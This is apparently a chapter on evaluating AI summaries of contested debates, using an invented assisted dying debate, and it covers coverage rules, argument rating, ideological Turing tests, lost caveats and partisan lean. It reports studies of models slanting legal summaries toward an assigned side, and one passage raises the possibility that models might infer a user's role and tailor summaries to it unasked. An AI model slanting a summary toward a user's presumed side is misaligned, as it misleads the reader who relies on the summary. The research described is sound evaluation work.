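A test like this can expose serious failures. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examines a summary of 75 comments by residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, on how to improve their city. An older extraction program made the summary by picking ten of the comments. With ten places for 75 people, any eight who agree on a statement have a claim to a place. About sixteen of the 75 comments concerned infrastructure and transit, but the program picked none of them. Half of the comments it picked were about urban planning and the environment, which made up only 16% of the 75.

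In the assisted dying debate, Summary 2 would pass the same rule. It has five statements for twenty speakers, so a group needs at least four members to be entitled to one. Only three people made the two missing objections, A2 and A3. All six opponents agree with A1, so they could count as one group, but that group already has a statement. Only one speaker made A3, so a rule based on numbers doesn't require the summary to include it, even though no supporter answered it. The case for including A3 has to be based on its strength.

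## Judging whether each side's strongest reasoning survives

People may use "strongest argument" to mean the best reasoned one, the most persuasive one, or the one a position's own advocates rely on most. In the assisted dying debate, these could be three different objections.

A3 is probably the best reasoned, because unreliable six-month prognoses undermine the bill's own condition and no supporter replied to this objection. The evidence for A2 is mixed, but a warning that the law will spread may move an undecided reader more than a point about medical forecasting. A1 is the objection most opponents would probably fight for, although supporters have an answer to it. Summary 2 keeps only A1, so whether it keeps the opponents' strongest argument depends on which kind of strength the evaluator measures.

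### Rating arguments one at a time

Research on argument quality often separates cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. An argument is cogent if its premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps to settle the dispute, which includes dealing with the obvious replies. Cogency and reasonableness both concern how well reasoned an argument is. None of the three measures how much advocates rely on the argument, so an evaluator has to ask the advocates.

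Suppose a panel rates the three objections from 1 to 5, and fifty opponents of assisted dying each name the one they would least want a summary to leave out:

| Objection | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Opponents who would least want to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (pressure) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 26 |
| A2 (widening) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 9 |
| A3 (prognoses) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 15 |

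A3 is the best reasoned of these arguments, A2 is the most persuasive, and A1 is the advocates' choice. Averaging the three ratings would put A3 first and hide that A2 persuades more people. It is better to report the ratings separately and note which of the leading arguments the summary kept. Advocates' answers also need some care, because people may name the argument that best expresses who they are. Asking which argument, if refuted, would most change their minds may produce a different list.

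One group of raters can score an argument in the speaker's words while another group scores the summary's version. A lower score for the summary's version suggests that the summary has weakened the argument. The evaluator can also measure effectiveness directly by asking readers for their position on the bill, showing each of them one randomly chosen objection, and asking for their position again.

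Polished wording can affect ratings too. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts, and five people rated each anonymised debate, scoring the debaters on eleven dimensions. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but only equalled them on most substantive dimensions, such as evidence and originality. If a summary states one side's reasons more crisply than the other's, raters may mistake the crisper writing for stronger reasoning.

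### Comparing arguments in pairs

Many people find it easier to choose between two arguments than to give either one a mark out of five. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each argument a strength s, a positive number, and predicts how often one argument will beat another:

probability that i beats j = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose sixty undecided readers compare every pair of objections and choose the one that gives them more reason to oppose the bill. A2 beats A3 in 36 of the 60 comparisons and A1 in 45, and A3 beats A1 in 40. Strengths of 3 for A2, 2 for A3 and 1 for A1 fit these results exactly:

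A2 against A3: 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.60 = 36 ÷ 60

A2 against A1: 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 = 45 ÷ 60

A3 against A1: 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.67 = 40 ÷ 60

Readers' actual choices rarely fit one set of strengths exactly, so software calculates the strengths that make those choices most probable. The method suits long debates because readers don't have to compare every pair of arguments, as long as the comparisons link all the arguments, directly or indirectly.

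Ryu and colleagues used it to rank models by how faithfully they restated arguments. They converted the strengths to a scale like chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result. GPT-5.2 was rated 1,131 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 976, so GPT-5.2 should win about 71% of the comparisons between them.

A model judge can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, but the evaluator has to control for its biases. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) had models judge opposing stances on questions without a consensus answer. The researchers limited each stance to 100 words because judges tend to favour longer texts, allowed ties, and ran three rounds of judging. Another copy of the model checked that neither text conceded anything to the other side. They also replaced the texts with bare answers such as "Yes" and "No" to test whether a judge favoured a stance when given no reasons.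 An evaluator could run the same check for assisted dying by showing the judge only the answers "for" and "against".

Judges may also respond to who is arguing. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) used reconstructed Debate.org conversations and controlled experiments, and found that models from several families were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. A user's political orientation still mattered when the researchers varied the stance separately, so evaluators should remove party labels and similar clues before a model compares arguments.

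Using several model judges doesn't remove a bias they share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. The model judges were too generous in assessing the hardest step, proportionality, which is whether a restriction on a right goes further than its purpose justifies. Many moral disputes also depend on weighing a freedom against a harm, so human ratings are especially important in those disputes.

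### The ideological Turing test

A panel's ratings don't show whether the people who hold a position would recognise it in the summary. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this on the website Econlib (2011). He was responding to Paul Krugman, another economist, who had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan based his test on Alan Turing's, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

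Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan wanted to compare people from the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's views would prove little.

Another post on Econlib describes a similar experiment from 1972. Students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for both sides, and a second group of students judged the statements written for their own side. Both hawks and doves rejected more of these statements when their opponents had written them than when their own side had.

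People have done better in recent experiments. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) studied disagreements in the UK about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. For each topic, 100 people on each side wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. The researchers removed sarcasm and put everything in the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". Another 400 people per topic then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

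In *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026), an imitated reason passed if people who really held the position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. The pass rates were 54% for vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism. Because the threshold is an average, many genuine reasons must also fall below it, so the 46% failure rate for vaccines can't be taken as the rate at which people misunderstood their opponents. The share of genuine reasons that pass would be a better benchmark than 100%.

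Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a version closer to Caplan's, but without the conversation. The researchers asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with the party assigned at random, so about half were pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. They did no better than chance, even on statements from their own party. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the real and fake statements differed in ways that readers missed. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a reader in 2024, it was even more likely than people to judge a statement real.

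The result can depend on the topic and the task. Another study, noted in Experimental History, found that people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. Explaining in a hundred words why someone belongs to a party may require little more than familiar talking points, which are common in a language model's training data. A summary of a particular debate is harder to fake because it has to contain the reasons the speakers gave.

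### Running the test on summaries

To test a summary of the opponents' case, an evaluator asks several opponents of assisted dying to summarise their side's speeches from the same transcript, at the same length as the model's summary. Other opponents, who have read the transcript, then judge the human and model summaries without knowing who wrote them. The evaluator repeats this with supporters and their case. People from the other side shouldn't decide whether a summary passes, because in that study of the two American parties, Democrats were more likely to call Republican statements fake, whether real or not.

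Caplan's question of which person is an impostor causes a problem when one of the writers is a model. *A moral Turing test* (2026) asked people to tell whether a person or a language model had written justifications for moral and non-moral choices. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. A model's summary could therefore fail because it sounds like a model, even if it states the position perfectly. Removing obvious formatting differences helps, but it is safer to ask judges how well each text states their side's case as the speakers made it.

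Suppose 400 opponents take part. Half of them rate summaries written by other opponents, and half rate the model's, on a scale from 1 to 7. The human summaries average 5.2 and the model's 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups.

standard error of the difference = 1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.15

95% confidence interval = −0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = −0.49 to 0.09

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how much worse the model can be and still pass. If the limit is half a point, the model passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.5, as it barely does here. With 50 raters in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.79 to 0.39. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the model would fail because it could easily be more than half a point worse. If models passed whenever their scores did not differ significantly from the human score, using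 fewer raters would make it easier to pass.

Ten raters from each side were enough for Brand and colleagues because they averaged ratings over hundreds of reasons. If ten people rated a single summary with the same spread of ratings, the average would be uncertain by almost a point in either direction. The calculation above also assumes that each person gives one rating. An evaluator needs several debates and several human writers on each side to judge a summarising system rather than a single summary.

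Summary 2 gives the opponents only one sentence, about pressure, and would presumably score far below their own summaries. But opponents might approve of a summary that added the sanctity of life to their case, or not notice that A3 was missing if they had never relied on it, so the test can only supplement the checks on statements and key points.

### When a summary improves an argument

A summariser could get higher ratings from opponents by strengthening A1, for example by adding that two doctors who meet a patient briefly are unlikely to detect pressure from the family. This is a good answer to F4, but no opponent gave it.

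The rubric that Ryu and colleagues gave their model judge penalises additions of this kind. The judge compares two restatements of an argument on accuracy, completeness and parsimony. For each criterion, it declares a tie or names a winner, using one to four plus signs to show the size of the gap. It then chooses an overall winner. Under accuracy, strengthening a weak argument counts as misrepresentation, as does distorting it. Under completeness, a restatement should reproduce gaps in the original reasoning, not fill them. Under parsimony, a premise that repairs a fallacy is an unnecessary addition, but the judge can accept a linking premise that the author clearly implied. If one summary gives A1 as the opponents stated it and another adds the reply about brief meetings, the plain version wins on accuracy and parsimony, and the two tie on completeness.

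One argument in their collection concludes that there are no objective moral absolutes. Its premises are that if there were none, cultures would disagree widely about moral questions, and that they do. The conclusion doesn't follow, because cultures could also disagree if absolutes existed and people were mistaken about them. The system's restatement keeps the faulty step. A charitable editor might have reversed the first premise to say that if cultures disagree widely, there are no absolutes. That would make the argument valid, but it would commit the writer to a different and more questionable premise.

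Their system looks for fallacies before it restates an argument. When the original had a fault in its logical form, as this one does, the judge preferred restatements made with that step in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 67% for other fallacies and 56% for arguments with no fallacy. We would expect this pattern if the step mainly stops the system from repairing bad arguments.

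The same system can also weaken an argument, because a check of logical form can't show which details make the argument persuasive. In one example, the author argues that a society that allows contraception should allow abortion, and adds that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. The system deleted the premise about the pill because the logical proof worked without it, and its own judge then accepted the restatement as complete. Yet the pill may be the most persuasive part of the comparison, since it makes contraception and abortion harder to tell apart.

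### When the model has a side

Lawyers often want a summary that helps their client. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama-3.3-70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in different roles. For criminal cases, the roles were judge, prosecutor, defence attorney and no role at all. For private cases, attorneys for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence attorney. Other models then listed the facts and the steps of legal reasoning in each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which ones each summary included:

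favourability = share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included

Summaries for attorneys generally included fewer facts than those for a judge or for no stated role. The results for reasoning were less clear. In criminal cases, favourability to the defence was as follows, according to two model judges:

| Role | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | −0.025 | −0.036 |
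| No role | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | −0.093 | −0.105 |

All the summaries kept more of the reasoning that went against the defence than of the reasoning that favoured it, perhaps because the prosecution had won 57% of the cases. The difference was smallest in summaries for a defence attorney and largest in those for a prosecutor. But these two roles differed by only about seven percentage points, which is not much more than the variation between combinations of models. In private cases, the two judges disagreed about which party's attorney got the more favourable reasoning.

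Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a sharper contrast, though they reviewed only five criminal cases. They found all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Counting the reasons in a summary doesn't capture their order or emphasis, or the rebuttals that the defence prompt asked for. It also treats a side remark the same as the ground on which the court decided the case.

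The attorney prompts called for arguments that supported the client, so some partiality was to be expected. The prosecutor prompt called for both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law requires. Cho and colleagues warn that models could come to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and tailor summaries to it without being asked. Someone who wants a neutral summary of the assisted dying debate should at least not tell the model which side they are on.

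Even without an assigned role, a model might argue better for a position it favours. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral and other contested questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated and reworded the questions, kept the 145 that all the models answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. The models then debated one another in three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. All four were more persuasive when defending the answer they had given earlier.

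The quality ratings showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments that each of the four models had made for and against its own earlier answer. For all four, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant, and these arguments tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models.

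There may be a simpler explanation for the difference in persuasiveness. When several debates covered the same question, Haiku picked the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If Haiku already shared the debaters' views, those views would usually win even if the arguments for them were no better. The researchers recognise that the judge's beliefs probably mattered, but they did not measure them, and they used no human judges. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that models write worse arguments for positions they disfavour. (Paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides, test for that more directly.)

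### Panels drawn from both sides

Human judges have opinions too, and averaging their ratings can hide an important disagreement. Suppose the sixty people who compared A3 with A1 were thirty supporters and thirty opponents of the bill instead of undecided readers. A3 still wins 40 of the 60 comparisons, but 28 of those votes come from supporters and 12 from opponents. The combined ranking puts A3 first, although most opponents prefer A1. An evaluator should report both results. The groups may differ because supporters find A3 harder to answer, while opponents care more about the people A1 is meant to protect.

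Panels should have equal numbers from each side, even if the public is divided 80 to 20. Suppose supporters rate a summary of the opponents' case 5.5 out of 7 on average, and opponents rate it 4.1. With 80 supporters and 20 opponents, the overall average is 5.2, so the summary looks good even though the people whose case it describes are much less satisfied. Weighting the two groups equally gives 4.8, but the separate group averages are more informative than either combined figure.

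Many people disagree with their party about assisted dying, so evaluators should ask for each person's position on the issue, before showing any arguments, rather than infer it from party membership. They should also recruit more people from whichever side is harder to find. The researchers who studied the American parties ran a separate round of recruitment for Republicans, who are less common in online samples. People on the same side may also have different reasons. Religious objectors and disability campaigners may both oppose the bill, but they would probably name different arguments as the one they would least want to lose.

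Some disagreement between raters is not political. The annotators of the Swiss summaries had similar legal training and no assigned side, yet their agreement on which summaries were favourable was only moderate in criminal cases (a kappa of 0.47) and lower in private ones (0.28). If two raters from the same side disagree about as often as two raters from opposite sides, the cause is more likely to be an unclear question or a difficult text than politics.

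## Checking that caveats and uncertainty survive

A summary can keep the best argument on each side and still change what the speakers claimed. Summary 2 changed F2 by dropping "in a small minority of cases", and the change passed both the check on statements and the check on key points.

### What can go missing

Speakers limit their claims in several ways, and a summary can lose any of them.

| What is lost | Before | After | Does the first version entail the second? |
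|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A1: vulnerable people may feel pressure | Vulnerable people will feel pressure | No |
| Limit of scope | F2: palliative care cannot relieve suffering in a small minority of cases | Palliative care cannot relieve some suffering | Yes |
| Condition | F1: dying adults should be free to decide how their lives end | Adults should be free to decide how their lives end | No |
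| Concession to the other side | A2: eligibility may widen, as it has in some countries but not in others | Eligibility may widen, as it has in some countries | Yes |
| Attribution | A3: opponents warn that six-month prognoses are often wrong | Six-month prognoses are often wrong | No |
| Stated gap in the evidence | F4, with an admission that nobody knows how often doctors miss signs of pressure | F4 without the admission | Yes |

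(The admission in the last row is an addition, because nobody in the invented debate mentions a gap in the evidence.)

The last column matters because statement checks test for entailment. A good checker should flag the lost hedge and the lost condition, since both make a claim stronger than the original, but it has no reason to flag the rows marked "yes". It can also miss lost attribution, because the summary exactly matches the opponent's own sentence about prognoses in the transcript. It can miss added doubt too. "This will happen" entails "this may happen", so a summary could make one side sound unsure of everything and still pass.

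A faithful summary keeps the speaker's level of certainty, even when the evidence supports a different one. Suppose good research had shown that vulnerable patients do feel pressure to ask for death. "Vulnerable people will feel pressure" would then be closer to the truth than A1, but it would still misreport opponents who said only "may". Likewise, a faithful summary of an overconfident speech attributes the overconfident claim to the speaker without softening it.

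### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion using a score c for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1:

change in certainty = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

certainty distortion = rewrites in which the change is not zero ÷ all rewrites

The measure counts increases and decreases in certainty separately. It doesn't account for the size of a change, so changing "may" to "might well" counts as much as changing "may" to "does".

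Scoring each text separately was too crude. One older classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. The judge sees them as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which is the original, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

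To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs, with about eleven people on each pair. They often disagreed: their agreement was only about 0.25 on a measure similar to kappa. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. So the judge is at least as good as one randomly chosen person, which is not a high standard.

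Even an average over hundreds of the judge's verdicts may include false alarms. In an early trial with a simpler set of answers, the judge recognised 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 sentences whose certainty was meant to stay the same, and in nine of those 13 it reported an increase. A distortion rate of 12% could therefore consist mostly of false alarms, though most of the rates in the main experiment were much higher.

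### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased the sentences from both sets. They also rewrote the scientific ones as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the medical ones for patients. These are the percentages of rewrites that changed the certainty:

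| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Medicine, paraphrase | Medicine, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

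In one medical example, a heart that "appears top normal in size" became one that "is a normal size". In the news task, Claude and Gemini tended to use openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original "We find". Journalism encourages that style, but the same judge found distortion in only 23.9% of real news reports of these findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and a different task.

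Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced on the science sentences, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the medical ones. If most of the originals were tentative, some imbalance would be inevitable, because a tentative claim has more room to become firmer. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers ranked the sentences by certainty and compared equal numbers from the top and bottom. On science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones less certain. Shorter rewrites have less room for hedges, but length did not fully explain the effect either.

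Larger models didn't consistently distort less. On the news task, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, about the same as its smallest version's. GPT-5.4 did raise certainty less often than the smallest version, in 15% of rewrites instead of 23%.

Single sentences are very different from a debate, so the researchers also had the five models summarise or paraphrase 500 academic abstracts. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original. This rate is lower than for single sentences, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human ratings as thoroughly as the sentence version, so the exact ratios are provisional.

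Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When models paraphrased their own paraphrases of scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With X-ray reports, the change kept growing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. Two-level staging, which evened out the treatment of speakers in the European Parliament debates, rewrites each speech three times. A system that uses it should compare the final version with the original speech, because small changes could add up even if each version looks faithful to the one before.

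### Conclusions that become too broad

A claim can also cover more people or situations than the original did, without sounding any more confident. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

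- It described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a sentence a generic.
- It used the present tense, where the past tense would have limited the result to the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that, at two specified weekly doses, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama-3.3-70B's summary stated that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

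The odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for the models' summaries of abstracts as for the abstracts themselves. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama-3.3-70B often broadened conclusions, while summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio doesn't mean that broad conclusions were almost five times as common. If 30% of the expert summaries contained one, about 68% of the models' summaries would. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might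 have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

Models may write overly broad summaries partly because they interpret generic sentences more broadly than the authors meant them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this explanation. It found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted such sentences differently.

### When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

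Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, checked whether individual hedges survived in a summary instead of judging the tone of the whole text. In 1,200 clinical documents, their program found 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the words that showed how sure the doctor was, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". Three models then summarised the documents for other clinicians. About half of the findings appeared in the summaries. Of these, only 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38% to 42% became definite statements, 5% or 6% moved part of the way towards certainty, and about 2% became less certain.

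This tilt towards certainty is much larger than the one Belem and colleagues found in single sentences. One reason may be that Du and colleagues favoured documents with many different levels of uncertainty, which give a model more hedges to lose. Their scale also treats words that rule a finding out, such as "no" and "without", as its most certain level. About a third of the pairs involve such words, so the figures don't describe hedges alone. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds also checked a sample of the pairs and found that the program had extracted only 82% of them correctly. Even so, both studies found, using quite different methods, that models add certainty more often than they remove it.

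BERTScore was about 82% under all conditions, so it did not reveal the problem. The models could evidently recognise hedges when asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level of certainty 78% of the time in a direct test, but preserved it for only 46% of the findings in its summaries. A model may therefore catch lost hedges in its own summaries if it checks them in a separate step.

### What instructions and settings change

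A general instruction to be accurate can make a model more likely to overgeneralize. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary. The share of summaries that broadened a narrow conclusion rose from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, but fell from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as people who try not to think of something can end up thinking of it more.

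More specific instructions worked better, at least with the newer models in the other two studies. Du and colleagues told the models to use only the source and to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The share of findings that kept their level of certainty rose to between 56% and 63%, and the share that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting. Only the third removed most of the bias towards greater certainty. About four in ten rewrites still changed the certainty, but were about as likely to lower it as to raise it.

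The evidence on decoding settings is mixed. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased distortion in every model they tested, by 9% to 20%. Their study used different models and measured tone instead of breadth, so both results may be right. Anyone choosing a setting for political summaries would have to test it on political text.

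### Reports that combine many sources

A summary of a debate also has to combine texts that disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested this in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), using research reports that AI systems wrote from many documents. They call a conclusion smoothed if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

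Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice for each one, first for support and then for anything that limits or contradicts it. A program groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, the level at which the researchers consider a claim materially misleading. The figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, so the problem persists even in recent systems.

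The second search would be useful for political debates. The omission test by Karkehabadi and colleagues worked only if someone had specified which fact to look for. A program that searches the speeches for anything that limits the claim "palliative care cannot relieve some suffering" should find "in a small minority of cases" even if nobody had listed it.

### What carries over to moral and political text

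All these figures come from science, medicine and research reports, not from summaries of moral or political debates. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, although they studied editing. They had three models revise 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Another student had listed four objections to the cars before coming out in favour of them. GPT-5-mini's general revision reduced the list to an admission that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. The researchers chose these cases to show the problem, so the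 examples don't indicate how common it is.

Using a language model can also make written opinions less firm. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use one. Those who relied on it heavily took a neutral position nearly 70% more often. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The result is still a reason to check political summaries for added doubt as well as added certainty.

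*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased, but not enough to offset this loss. In a parliamentary speech, "I think" may express real doubt or just be polite. Deleting the polite kind does no harm, so a simple count of hedges would exaggerate how much uncertainty a summary leaves out.

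The bigger difference is that people usually qualify moral claims with conditions instead of probabilities. The supporter who made F1, for example, claims that dying adults should be free to decide how their lives end, but might oppose that freedom for healthy adults. Other moral claims hold only if the person consents, or only if nothing more important is at stake. Someone who calls respect for life a strong reason to reject the bill has not said that it settles the question.

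The measures from science would often miss the loss of such conditions. "Adults should be free to decide" sounds no more confident than "dying adults should be free to decide", so the judge used by Belem and colleagues might well find no difference. The criteria used by Peters and Chin-Yee would classify both versions as broad, because both are in the present tense and say what should happen. For moral text, it is better to ask a judge which version applies to more people or situations, and whether it leaves out any exceptions.

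It's also unclear whether a model's opinions affect which claims it strengthens. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between models' beliefs about scientific findings and how the models changed the stated certainty of those findings. Models may behave differently on abortion or assisted dying, where their training may have given them firmer views.

### A checklist for caveats

Sheth and colleagues published the thirty questions that their judge answers about a summary. A language model wrote the questions, and many overlap. Six concern certainty, but almost all of those are about claims that have become too strong, and none covers concessions. The checklist below draws on these questions and fills those gaps.

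| Question | Summary 2 |
|---|---|
| Do hedges keep their strength? | Yes. A1 still has "may". |
| Do words for amounts and frequencies keep their meaning? | No. "In a small minority of cases" became "some". |
| Do claims keep their conditions and exceptions? | Partly. F1 is still about dying adults, but the bill's six-month limit is missing. |
| Do proposals and predictions remain proposals and predictions? | Yes. Two doctors "would" check requests. |
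| Do concessions to the other side survive? | No. The only one was in A2, which is missing. |
| Do stated gaps in the evidence survive? | The debate has none. |
| Does each disputed claim still belong to the people who made it? | Mostly, but "point out" treats F2 and F3 as established. |
| Has the summary added any other certainty or doubt? | No. |

Two of these faults also occur in Summary 1. Neither summary explains what the bill would do. A reader could guess at the six-month limit from the objection about prognoses in Summary 1, but not from anything in Summary 2. Both summaries also say that supporters "point out" that palliative care cannot relieve some suffering, which implies that this is true, while opponents only "warn". Replacing "point out" with "say" and opening with a sentence about the proposal would fix both summaries.

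To compare many summaries, an evaluator can turn the checklist into a score. Du and colleagues kept lost findings separate from lost hedges, and the same separation works here:

caveats kept = qualifications the summary keeps ÷ qualifications on the points it includes

The debate contains six qualifications: "dying" in F1, "in a small minority of cases" in F2, "may" in A1, "may" and the mixed record of other countries in A2, and "often" in A3. Summary 1 keeps all six. Summary 2 omits A2 and A3 entirely, so only the other three qualifications count towards its score. It keeps 1 out of 2 for supporters and 1 out of 1 for opponents. On this score alone, it seems to treat opponents better, even though it leaves out two of their points, so the score has to appear beside coverage for each side.

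The evaluator should also record which side each change helps. For example, the lost caveat on F2 makes the case for the bill look stronger. A model can be biased even if it increases and decreases certainty equally often, because it could make every supporter sound surer and every opponent less sure.

A test with planted caveats can reveal a habit like that, though a single summary can't. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes finance texts written for this purpose, in which every claim has a narrow scope, such as retail clients in one region during one quarter. A summariser that drops these limits makes the claims sound universal. For politics, an evaluator could write short debates in which both sides have the same number and kinds of caveats, then swap the caveats between the sides and run the test again. If the summariser keeps "in a small minority of cases" when opponents say it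 but drops it when supporters do, the caveat's wording can't explain the difference.

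## Testing whether a model leans to one side

A model leans politically if it treats one side better than the other across many outputs. One summary isn't enough to show this, so tests collect hundreds or thousands of outputs. Tests that give the model a source text are closer to summarising than tests that only ask it a question.

### Summaries of news articles

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on five issues in American politics. Four models wrote three summaries of each article: one aligned with Democratic views, one aligned with Republican views and one neutral. The researchers then measured how well a classifier could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set:

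polarization index = success at separating Democratic from neutral − success at separating Republican from neutral

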